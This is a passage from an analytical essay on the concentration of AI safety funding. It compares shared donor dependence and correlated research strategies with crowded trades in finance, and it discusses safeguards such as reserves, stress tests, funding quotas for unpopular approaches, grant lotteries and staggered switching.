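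Even 3.0 is slightly too high, because some funders distribute money from the same people. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main round in 2026, and about $5 million of the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme. Adding these to Coefficient's billion raises the share to 56%. The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists both Coefficient and SFF among the group's supporters in 2025. A group supported by both in 2026 may be receiving Moskovitz's money through each of them.

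The funding for small grants overlaps in a similar way. The Long-Term Future Fund gave individuals and new projects $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but it recorded only $1.2 million in grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200. In September it also took over Coefficient's programme for people who want to move into the field, but more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from a single Coefficient grant.

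Groups know about this risk but find it hard to reduce. Muehlhauser (2026) says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that some of Coefficient's grantees have gaps in their budgets because they are looking for other donors, whose money is scarcer. If Coefficient halved its giving, the field would lose $500 million a year. The next two funders together expect to give $450 million, so they would have to more than double their giving to replace it.

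A funder can also cut off applicants even when it has plenty of money. Muehlhauser, who makes grants at Coefficient, explains that its AI teams shifted towards creating new organisations as they came to expect advanced AI sooner. This takes much more staff time per dollar, so they closed one of their open calls for proposals. Anyone planning to apply lost the chance because the funder's timelines had changed.

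So far, shorter timelines have mostly meant more money for grantees. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026. The head of this grantmaking, who wrote the post, cites faster AI progress, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. One of Coefficient's teams plans specifically for AI arriving within a few years, while the others plan for a range of timelines, which protects grantees somewhat if the short forecasts are wrong.

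### Government money and the grants of 2024

Governments are the most obvious alternative to a few rich donors. In the dataset of 323 events, government bodies gave about $339 million of the $764 million in itemised grants, while Open Philanthropy gave $177 million. The dataset's compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

That conclusion looks premature. The government figures include whole programme budgets, some spread over several years, and much of that money presumably pays for the institutes' own staff. The philanthropic figures leave a lot out. Coefficient's own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, more than all the government money in the dataset. An independent group that loses its Coefficient grant would probably have to replace it with private money.

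The dataset also records 24 organisations founded in 2024, many of them with one to five employees, and only 7 in 2025. The compiler warns that these counts depend on how much was recorded as well as how much happened. For the early years, the compiler relied mainly on retrospectives, which mention only what people later thought important. For 2024 and 2025, the compiler searched original announcements in far more detail, and 2024 became the fullest year in the dataset. The drop in 2025 may therefore mean only that the search found fewer foundings.

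A separate count of safety papers rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. The count depends on which phrases authors use, but it supports the claim that the field has grown quickly. Many of the newest groups are probably too small to have much money in reserve.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The rest went to interpretability, robustness, field building and several other areas. The post projected that grants outside evaluations would be 83% lower in 2024 than in 2022. That drop is doubtful because the author spent only a few hours on the analysis and classified most grants by their titles. Coefficient's later total for 2024 is also six times the post's $28 million, though it includes security and field building.

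The large share for evaluations is easier to believe, because most of those grants came from one call for proposals on testing language models. Such a call can bring many groups into a topic in the same year, and their grants may end at about the same time. Evaluations at least have other funders. The dataset lists about $97 million for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025 and mostly from governments, but only about $1 million for interpretability.

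### Donors who own shares in AI

Todd (2024) warned in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that AI safety donors might lose money at the same time. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, still seemed to own shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Todd estimated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. If it did, other risky investments would probably fall too, so some donors might lose half their wealth.

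The link to AI companies has since become stronger. The OpenAI Foundation expects to be the second-largest funder on Manifund's list in 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable wealth. If donors gave away a tenth of it each year, 5% of their giving would match the combined amount that funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what would happen. If anything like this happens, the field will have many more donors, but most of their wealth will depend on two companies.

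When a donor has already promised money to existing grantees, a moderate fall in her wealth can cause a severe cut in funding for new applicants. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, of which $6 billion is in AI shares. She gives away 5% of her wealth each year, or $500 million, and has promised $300 million of that to existing grantees, which leaves $200 million for new applicants. If AI shares halve, her wealth falls by 30% to $7 billion, and she gives $350 million. After she keeps her promises, $50 million is left for new applicants, 75% less than before.

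The promises act like a fund's debt because they stay fixed while everything else absorbs the loss. But no bank enforces the donor's 5% rule, so she can give more than usual in a bad year, whereas a fund facing a margin call has to find cash or sell.

Some funders try to limit their financial exposure to AI companies, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

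### The share falls of July and October 2026

AI shares fell sharply twice in 2026, which gives a rough test of Todd's warning. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost about 10% in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*. In the second fall, Nvidia dropped 16.3% between 6 October and 4 November and almost 8% more the next day, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (2026).

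There is no evidence that either fall reduced a grant to an AI safety group. Funders increased their funding after the July fall. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. It had announced a $1 billion gift to the charity evaluator GiveWell on 23 July, while shares were falling, and had lowered its standard for funding that year, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. At the end of September, SFF recommended more than twice the upper end of its estimate for its main round.

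A few funders closed or paused programmes in 2026, but for other reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction, and the Future of Life Institute paused a fellowship for doctoral students while reassessing it. SFF's total shrank by about $1.4 million in early October, around the time it withdrew a grant because of the recipient's public statements.

This test offers only limited reassurance. Funders had probably been working on August's grants since before July, and a change in a foundation's budget may take a year to reach its grantees. Manifund's bulletin also predates the worst of the autumn losses, which followed large gains. The Standard's *Wall Street ends sharply lower on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results* (2026) reports that on 16 November an index of chip makers was still up about 43% for the year. A donor who had owned those shares since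 January was still richer for it, so 2026 hasn't shown what donors would do after a crash that left them poorer.

### The case for mission hedging

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means investing so that their money grows in the futures where their cause needs it most. As Todd describes it for AI safety, AI shares should rise if AI advances faster than expected, giving donors more to spend. If AI advances slowly, they will have less, but the danger will be less urgent.

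Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI advances quickly. A donor with $100 million can buy AI shares, which would triple if AI advances quickly and fall by 40% if it doesn't, or ordinary shares, which would rise by 20% either way. Both choices have an expected value of $120 million. The last two columns show the expected good from each choice, first if a dollar does twice as much good in the fast future as in the slow one, and then if it does half as much.

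| Investment | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | Good done if fast dollars count double | Good done if fast dollars count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $300m | $60m | 195 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary shares | $120m | $120m | 150 | 105 |

The case for mission hedging therefore depends on money being more useful when AI moves quickly. That is plausible, since there would be more urgent work to fund, but Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A donor whose fortune triples just as AI takes off may have little time left to spend it well. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on Todd's post, suggested the opposite hedge for people who think safety research will succeed only if progress is slow. They would want more money in the slow future, so they would hold investments that gain when AI shares fall.

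The hedge also fails if AI shares crash while AI keeps improving. If the shares also fell by 40% in half of the fast futures, the 195 in the table would drop to 135, which is less than for ordinary shares. Some of the fall in late 2026 seems to have been like this. AP's *Stocks tumble on Wall Street as Nvidia leads another sell-off* links it to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and to fears that politicians would restrict data centres. Restrictions might eventually slow AI, but a change of chief executive is very little evidence about when powerful AI will arrive.

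Greg Colbourn, another commenter, objected that donors who own shares in AI companies have a conflict of interest, like climate donors who invest in oil. He worried that owning the shares would make donors reluctant to support a pause in AI development. Michael St Jules replied that donors could hold the shares in a charitable fund, so that they wouldn't gain personally. Colbourn thought the bias would remain, because people also like the prospect of giving away a billion dollars.

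Todd shared the concern but thought selling would be very costly. If AI companies grew from 5% to 50% of the stock market, their shares would do ten times as well as the market, so a donor who held the whole market would miss 90% of the gain. That figure depends on the companies' starting share. St Jules noted that seven large technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, already made up about 30% of the S&P 500. If that is the right baseline and their share doubled to 60%, the donor would miss half the gain. That is still a lot of money, but it is a much weaker argument for accepting the conflict of interest.

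### A lost grant compared with a margin call

The FTX collapse was about as fast as a margin call, but most groups lose funding much more slowly:

| | Situational Awareness, July 2026 | FTX grants, November 2022 | An ordinary grant that ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Falling prices, visible every day | Almost none for grantees | The end date, known from the start |
| Time to react | Days | None | Usually months |
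| Help from the other side | Banks tried to arrange an orderly sale | The staff had resigned | Sometimes a final grant |
| Money already received | Lenders could claim the collateral | Might have to go back | The group keeps it |

Hindustan Times reports that three banks helped Situational Awareness reduce its positions without a rushed sale. Lenders have a reason to help, because they may also lose money if a client's holdings collapse. The FTX grantees had nobody to negotiate with. An escrow company owed FTX money from a deal involving Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, and for weeks the company apparently couldn't reach anyone who could take the money back.

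With an ordinary grant, a research group has the most warning of when its funding could end, but often can't tell whether the grant will be renewed. A fund manager can calculate how far prices must fall before the bank demands cash, but a research director usually has no comparable threshold, because a funder may change its priorities halfway through a grant and say so only at renewal. Several of Coefficient's recent grants run for two or three years, which at least delays the renewal decision.

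When some groups lose their grants, it can become harder for other groups to raise money. Suppose a set of donors has $5 million for new grants and normally receives $10 million of good applications, so it can fund half. If another funder collapses and its grantees apply to these donors for the $5 million they lost, applications rise to $15 million and the donors can fund only a third, which also lowers the chances of groups the failed funder never supported.

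The harm can also spread through services that many groups share. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says that MATS, a training programme it funds, trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year. If that money stopped, groups with no Coefficient grant would also have fewer people to hire. Todd describes a slower spiral, in which cuts hurt morale, low morale leads to public quarrels, and the quarrels attract hostile press. He offers no data for it, but the FTX collapse did leave grantees linked to a fraud they had no part in.

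When a group closes, however, other groups may gain by hiring its researchers. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. As long as that is true and some groups still have money, those researchers should be able to find other work in the field. But if most groups lose the same donor in the same month, few will be able to hire them.

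## Safeguards from finance and their counterparts in research

Regulators and fund managers have tried several ways to stop investors from all exiting the same position at once. Each has a rough equivalent for research groups that share a donor or follow the same forecasts, though few of these equivalents have been tested.

| Safeguard in finance | Record in finance | Research counterpart | Apparent record in AI safety |
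|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of positions | Compulsory for large US managers | Published plans and staffing | Partly tried |
| Limits on leverage | In force for some kinds of fund | Cash reserves and multi-year grants | Some multi-year grants |
| System-wide stress tests | UK has finished one and begun another | Joint exercise on who would switch | Proposal only |
| Penalties on common trades | Tested only on past prices | Money reserved for less popular approaches | Proposal only |
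| No close equivalent | | Lottery among sound proposals | Proposal only |

### Disclosure of positions

Disclosure should let managers see how crowded a trade is before they join it, but the quarterly lists of holdings that large US managers file come out late and omit much of what makes a position dangerous.

Situational Awareness's filing for 31 March 2026 was easy to misread. According to Hindustan Times, 62% of the $13.68 billion it reported came from put options, which are rights to sell at a set price and gain value when a share falls. The largest covered $2.04 billion of a fund that holds chip makers and $1.57 billion of Nvidia. The puts may have been insurance for Aschenbrenner's other holdings rather than a bet against chips, since falling chip shares nearly ruined him four months later. The filing didn't give the puts' expiry dates, Situational Awareness's borrowing or any offsetting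 positions.

The delay in disclosure also matters. *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026) reports that the fund revealed its SharonAI stake only on 16 November. An imitator would therefore have learned of the stake after the shares fell in October.

Some people copy disclosed holdings. In 2016 Goldman Sachs launched an exchange-traded fund that buys the shares appearing most often among hedge funds' largest reported positions. It is less clear how many people copied Aschenbrenner. Investors paid attention to his filings, as The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness* also describes, but that doesn't show how much they bought.

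Investors can also end up in the same trade because they use the same tools. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, discuss a strategy that uses language models to trade on news. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after these models became widely available. They attribute the fall to crowding, which is plausible, although the peaks may also have been partly luck.

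They therefore want firms to disclose the data feeds and AI models behind their trades. In their simulation of two trading systems that rely on a shared signal, the chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39% in calm markets to 79% under stress. Most of that rise comes from their assumption that each system's own chance of a loss rises from 60% to 85%, rather than from crowding. Two independent systems would both lose 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% under stress, so sharing a signal adds only 3 percentage points in calm markets and 7 under stress.

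Aldridge and Krawciw concede that disclosure wouldn't have prevented the falls in share prices in July 2026. But they argue that it would have helped Situational Awareness's lenders judge how much of the fund's risk other funds shared, and therefore whether to lend it so much.

Research groups already disclose more than hedge funds in some ways, since most publish what they work on. They less often publish how many people work on each project, when its funding ends, or what evidence would make them stop. If a public list showed that eighteen of the twenty people on a topic had grants ending in the same June, a funder could extend a few of those grants. The list would be more useful if it also gave the forecast behind each plan, because two groups on different topics may both rely on METR's chart.

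Such a list could also encourage copying. A small group that sees a respected laboratory leave a topic may follow it without asking why. Publishing the reason for each change would help, because the group could then check whether that reason applied to its own work.

### Limits on leverage and the trouble with buffers

Limiting leverage weakens the deleveraging spiral because funds with little debt seldom have to sell. Britain experienced such a spiral in 2022. Many of its pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy UK government bonds (gilts) so that the schemes' assets rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owe. When gilt prices collapsed that September, LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks to raise cash.

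Regulators then asked LDI funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in gilt yields. (A bond's yield, the annual return it offers a buyer, rises when its price falls.) In effect, this limits leverage. If a fund's bonds lose roughly 20% of their value for each point, a rise of 2.5 points halves their value, and the fund survives only if its leverage is below 2.

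The Bank of England (2024) found that the larger buffers helped. It asked around 50 financial firms how they would respond to a hypothetical crisis in which gilt yields rose by 1.15 points, slightly less than in 2022. In the exercise, investors other than banks sold only £4.7 billion of gilts. Some of the improvement came from the LDI funds having shrunk, from covering about £1.4 trillion of pension promises at the end of 2021 to £600 billion two years later.

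But the buffers also moved some of the selling into another market. In the exercise, LDI funds wanted to refill their buffers almost at once and asked pension schemes for about £16.5 billion. In most cases, the money came from selling particular assets, whatever the price, under instructions agreed in advance. These sales contributed to a sudden shortage of buyers for sterling corporate bonds.

The buffer rule doesn't cover hedge funds, which have since borrowed more. In October 2023 they were net lenders in the market for short-term loans secured on gilts, but a year later they were borrowing around £50 billion net. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that their leverage is still high by historical standards and that they use similar strategies in many countries' government bonds. It cites market intelligence that French yields rose partly because hedge funds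 cut their leverage, though the effects on other markets were limited.

A fund can also set its own limits. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest a schedule, agreed before any crisis and reviewed by someone other than the manager, that cuts leverage as losses grow. For example, a fund with $100 of its investors' money and $400 of shares would have $60 of that money and $360 of shares left after a 10% fall in prices. If it then sold $240 of the shares, a further 20% fall would cost it $24. If it sold nothing, the same fall would cost it $72, more than the $60 it had left. The schedule would have to differ between funds, because if they all cut their leverage after a 10% fall, they would all sell at once.

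Few research groups have much debt, but they have salaries to pay. With a reserve of six months' spending, a director who loses a grant has six months to find another donor before she must dismiss anyone. The LDI funds' experience suggests that funders shouldn't require groups to keep a reserve full at all times. Under that rule, a group that had just lost a grant would have to dismiss people to refill the reserve meant to protect their jobs.

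Reserves are also expensive. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so a six-month reserve for everything they fund would tie up more than $900 million. A shared reserve is cheaper if groups lose their funding at different times. If each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of losing its main grant in a year, a reserve that can cover three groups is enough in about 99% of years. If all ten depend on one donor, they may all need the reserve at once.

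Some donors already make multi-year grants, and staggering the end dates can protect grantees further. If a third of a donor's grantees come up for renewal each year, a change of priorities can end funding for only a third of them in the first year. Staggering wouldn't help if the donor collapsed, as the FTX Future Fund did, because a bankrupt donor can't pay for the remaining years it promised.

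### Stress tests that ask everyone at once

An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank could survive a crisis. The Bank of England used its 2024 exercise, its first "system-wide exploratory scenario", to study what would happen when banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms all tried to protect themselves at the same time.

The Bank gave each firm the same ten-day scenario of falling prices, including the failure of a medium-sized hedge fund. Firms started from their actual holdings on 31 October 2023 and reported day by day what they would buy, sell, borrow or lend. The Bank added up their answers and looked for expectations that couldn't all be true. It then told the firms what it had found, made the scenario worse to reflect their combined behaviour, and let them change their answers.

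The most useful finding was that some fund managers expected to borrow more than banks would lend. More than half of the managers thought they could meet some urgent needs by borrowing more against their bonds. The Bank of England found that over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. Banks were willing to renew almost all their existing loans, but they would have increased lending to fewer than 20% of these clients. A manager couldn't have discovered this by testing her own fund, because it depended on what the banks planned to do.

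Adding up the answers also revealed a shortage of buyers for corporate bonds. Firms wanted to sell roughly £7.5 billion of the safer sterling bonds within the two weeks, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Other buyers would have come in, but too slowly to make up the difference.

The numbers from such an exercise go out of date quickly. By the time the Bank published its report in November 2024, hedge funds had become large borrowers. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in banks' loans to hedge funds, could cause up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise. Firms also reported only what they intended to do, and a frightened manager may act differently. The Bank considers the exercise a better guide to how firms behave than to the size of a real crisis.

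The Bank of England's second exercise covers private markets, where firms lend to companies or buy them without using a public exchange. The scenario is a five-year global recession, and 46 firms are taking part voluntarily, according to the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee asked the Bank to hurry, but the Bank refused out of concern for the firms' workload. The final report is due in 2027, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026).

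A version for AI safety could be much smaller and faster. An organiser might ask thirty groups and their main funders to suppose that METR had just reported a model with a time horizon of one month. Each group would say which projects it would stop within three months, how many people it would reassign, and who it expected to take over the work it dropped. Funders would say which grants they would still renew.

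Suppose ten groups work on a slow topic. Eight say they would leave, but each expects most of the others to stay. The fund managers made the same kind of mistake about loans, and a second round would let some of the eight reconsider. The funders' answers could expose another mistake, such as five groups all counting on emergency money that a funder had set aside for one.

The organiser shouldn't be a large funder, because groups might tell it what they thought it wanted to hear. Even honest answers could do harm, because the two groups that had planned to stay might leave when they learned that eight others were going, particularly if they needed those colleagues. The organiser could reduce this risk by talking to funders before releasing the totals. Taking part would have to be voluntary, but 46 firms took part in the Bank's second exercise, which suggests that turnout could still be good.

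### Penalties on common trades and money for unpopular work

A fund that joins a crowded trade makes it more dangerous for everyone already in it, but it bears only part of that cost. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, work out how much too large this makes the crowd. Suppose $N$ identical funds each choose how much of the same trade to hold. Let $a$ be the trade's expected return, $h$ each fund's dislike of risk, and $L$ the harm that each unit held does to the return on every other unit. The amount each fund chooses for itself, and the amount that would be best for all of them together, are

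$$x_{\text{own}} = \frac{a}{h+L(N+1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\text{joint}} = \frac{a}{h+2LN}$$

With ten funds, $a$ and $h$ equal to 1 and $L$ equal to 0.1, each fund holds 0.48, though 0.33 would be better for the group. A toll equal to $L$ times the fund's own holding times everyone else's total holding would bring each fund down to 0.33. Unlike a simple limit on size, the toll would be zero for a fund alone in a trade.

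Nobody could charge this toll accurately without knowing every fund's holdings, so Benhamou and colleagues tested a substitute that a fund can apply to itself. Each week from 2012 to July 2026, their simulated portfolio held the three highest-scoring of ten exchange-traded funds (ETFs). The score rewarded returns over the past year and penalized ETFs that had most closely followed the main shared movement of the past two years.

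The penalty cut the portfolio's largest peak-to-trough fall from 23.6% to 14.1%, and its annual return from 9.2% to 8.0%. Simply taking less risk would have reduced the largest fall to 19.9%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement. The rest is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 3.3 percentage points worse to 18.4 points better. Benhamou and colleagues, who work at an investment-AI firm, also chose the penalty's strength while developing the test, and with a stronger penalty the largest fall was 20.3%. The test also doesn't show that crowding caused the shared movement, since economic news moves many assets together too.

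Fining research groups for working on a popular topic would be strange, but a funder could achieve much the same effect by reserving, say, a tenth of its budget for approaches that few people work on. As with the toll, the amount should depend on crowding, so the extra support should shrink as an approach attracts more groups. The funder would have to judge popularity by a project's assumptions, because otherwise groups could qualify by giving ordinary work an unusual name.

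Quotas may protect weak work. An approach may be unpopular because good researchers looked at it and found nothing. But a fairly weak project can still be the best use of the next grant. In the earlier example of ten groups, where the favourite approach is 60% likely to be right and the alternative is 40% likely, the tenth group on the favourite raises the field's chance of success by 1.6 percentage points. A lone group on the alternative would add as much even if its chance of solving the problem, when its approach is right, were only a fifth of the other groups' chance.

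That argument fails for approaches with very poor odds. If an approach has only a 5% chance of being right, a lone group of normal ability adds 1 point, so the money would do more good on the favourite. A quota therefore needs a minimum standard, and the funder should be free to leave some of the reserved money unspent. The funder should also review the approach at a fixed date, so that a project doesn't survive for years just because nobody else wants to do it.

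### Drawing lots

The reviewers who apply the minimum standard may share the field's tastes. A funder can limit their influence with a lottery, in which reviewers decide only whether each proposal is sound and the funder draws the winners at random from those that pass. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some of its grants this way.

Suppose forty proposals pass, thirty of them on the popular approach, and there is money for twenty. If reviewers rank the popular ones higher, all twenty grants go to those. With a lottery, about five should go to the other ten.

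A funder that draws lots among sound proposals ignores whatever the reviewers know about which are best. This matters little if the reviewers can't reliably tell the tenth-best proposal from the thirtieth, but it matters a lot if two or three are clearly outstanding. The funder could award those directly and draw lots for the rest. A lottery also can't add variety to the proposals, so if all forty are on the popular approach, all twenty grants will be too.

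### Staggered switching

Reserves and grants set aside for an approach can keep it going, but research groups still have to decide what to do in the month after an alarming result. They could agree that some will switch approaches at once while others wait for better evidence.

Suppose a new signal suggests that ten groups should change strategy. It has a 70% chance of being right, and everyone will know whether it is after six months. Switching takes a group three months, during which it does no useful work.

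A group that switches at once loses three months if the signal is right. If the signal is wrong, it loses nine, namely three to switch, three on the wrong strategy and three to switch back. Its expected loss is

$$0.7\times 3 + 0.3\times 9 = 4.8 \text{ months}$$

A group that waits loses nothing if the signal is wrong. If the signal is right, it loses six months on the wrong strategy and three more switching, so its expected loss is $0.7\times 9 = 6.3$ months. Each group on its own should therefore switch at once, but the field may prefer that some don't:

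| What the ten groups do | Expected loss per group | Months with nobody on the right strategy, if the signal is right | The same, if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switch at once | 4.8 | 3 | 9 |
| Nine switch, one waits | 4.95 | 3 | 0 |
| Five switch, five wait | 5.55 | 3 | 0 |
| All wait | 6.3 | 9 | 0 |

Moving half the groups now loses 0.75 months more per group than moving all of them, but it removes a 30% chance of nine months with nobody on the right strategy. Keeping back a single group removes the same risk and loses only a fifth of that extra time. Moving half is better only if one group couldn't continue the old work alone, for example because it needs colleagues to check its results.

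No group has a selfish reason to be the one that waits, since it would lose 1.5 months on average. The best candidates are groups that switch slowly, because one that needs six months to switch loses only 0.6 months by waiting. A funder could guarantee such a group's grant until the six months are over. If all the groups are equally quick, the funder could draw lots to decide which one waits.

The groups may also switch at different times without coordinating. With these numbers, a group should switch at once only if it thinks the signal is more than 60% likely to be right. If some groups put the probability at 55% and others at 80%, only the second set will switch at once. The groups need an arrangement mainly when they all agree about the signal, which is also when a shared error would do the most damage.

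Someone who expects powerful AI soon will object that the field doesn't have time to wait. If the signal points to short timelines and is right, each month may matter more. If those months count double, a group that waits loses the equivalent of 5.7 months instead of 1.5. That is a strong argument against holding back five of ten groups, but a weaker one against holding back one.

A short deadline also makes switching less attractive. Suppose only six months remain whether the signal is right or wrong, so no group has time to correct a mistake. Switching at once then has an expected loss of 3.9 months, only slightly less than the 4.2 months for staying. With three months left, switching would take all of a group's remaining time, so every group should stay where it is.
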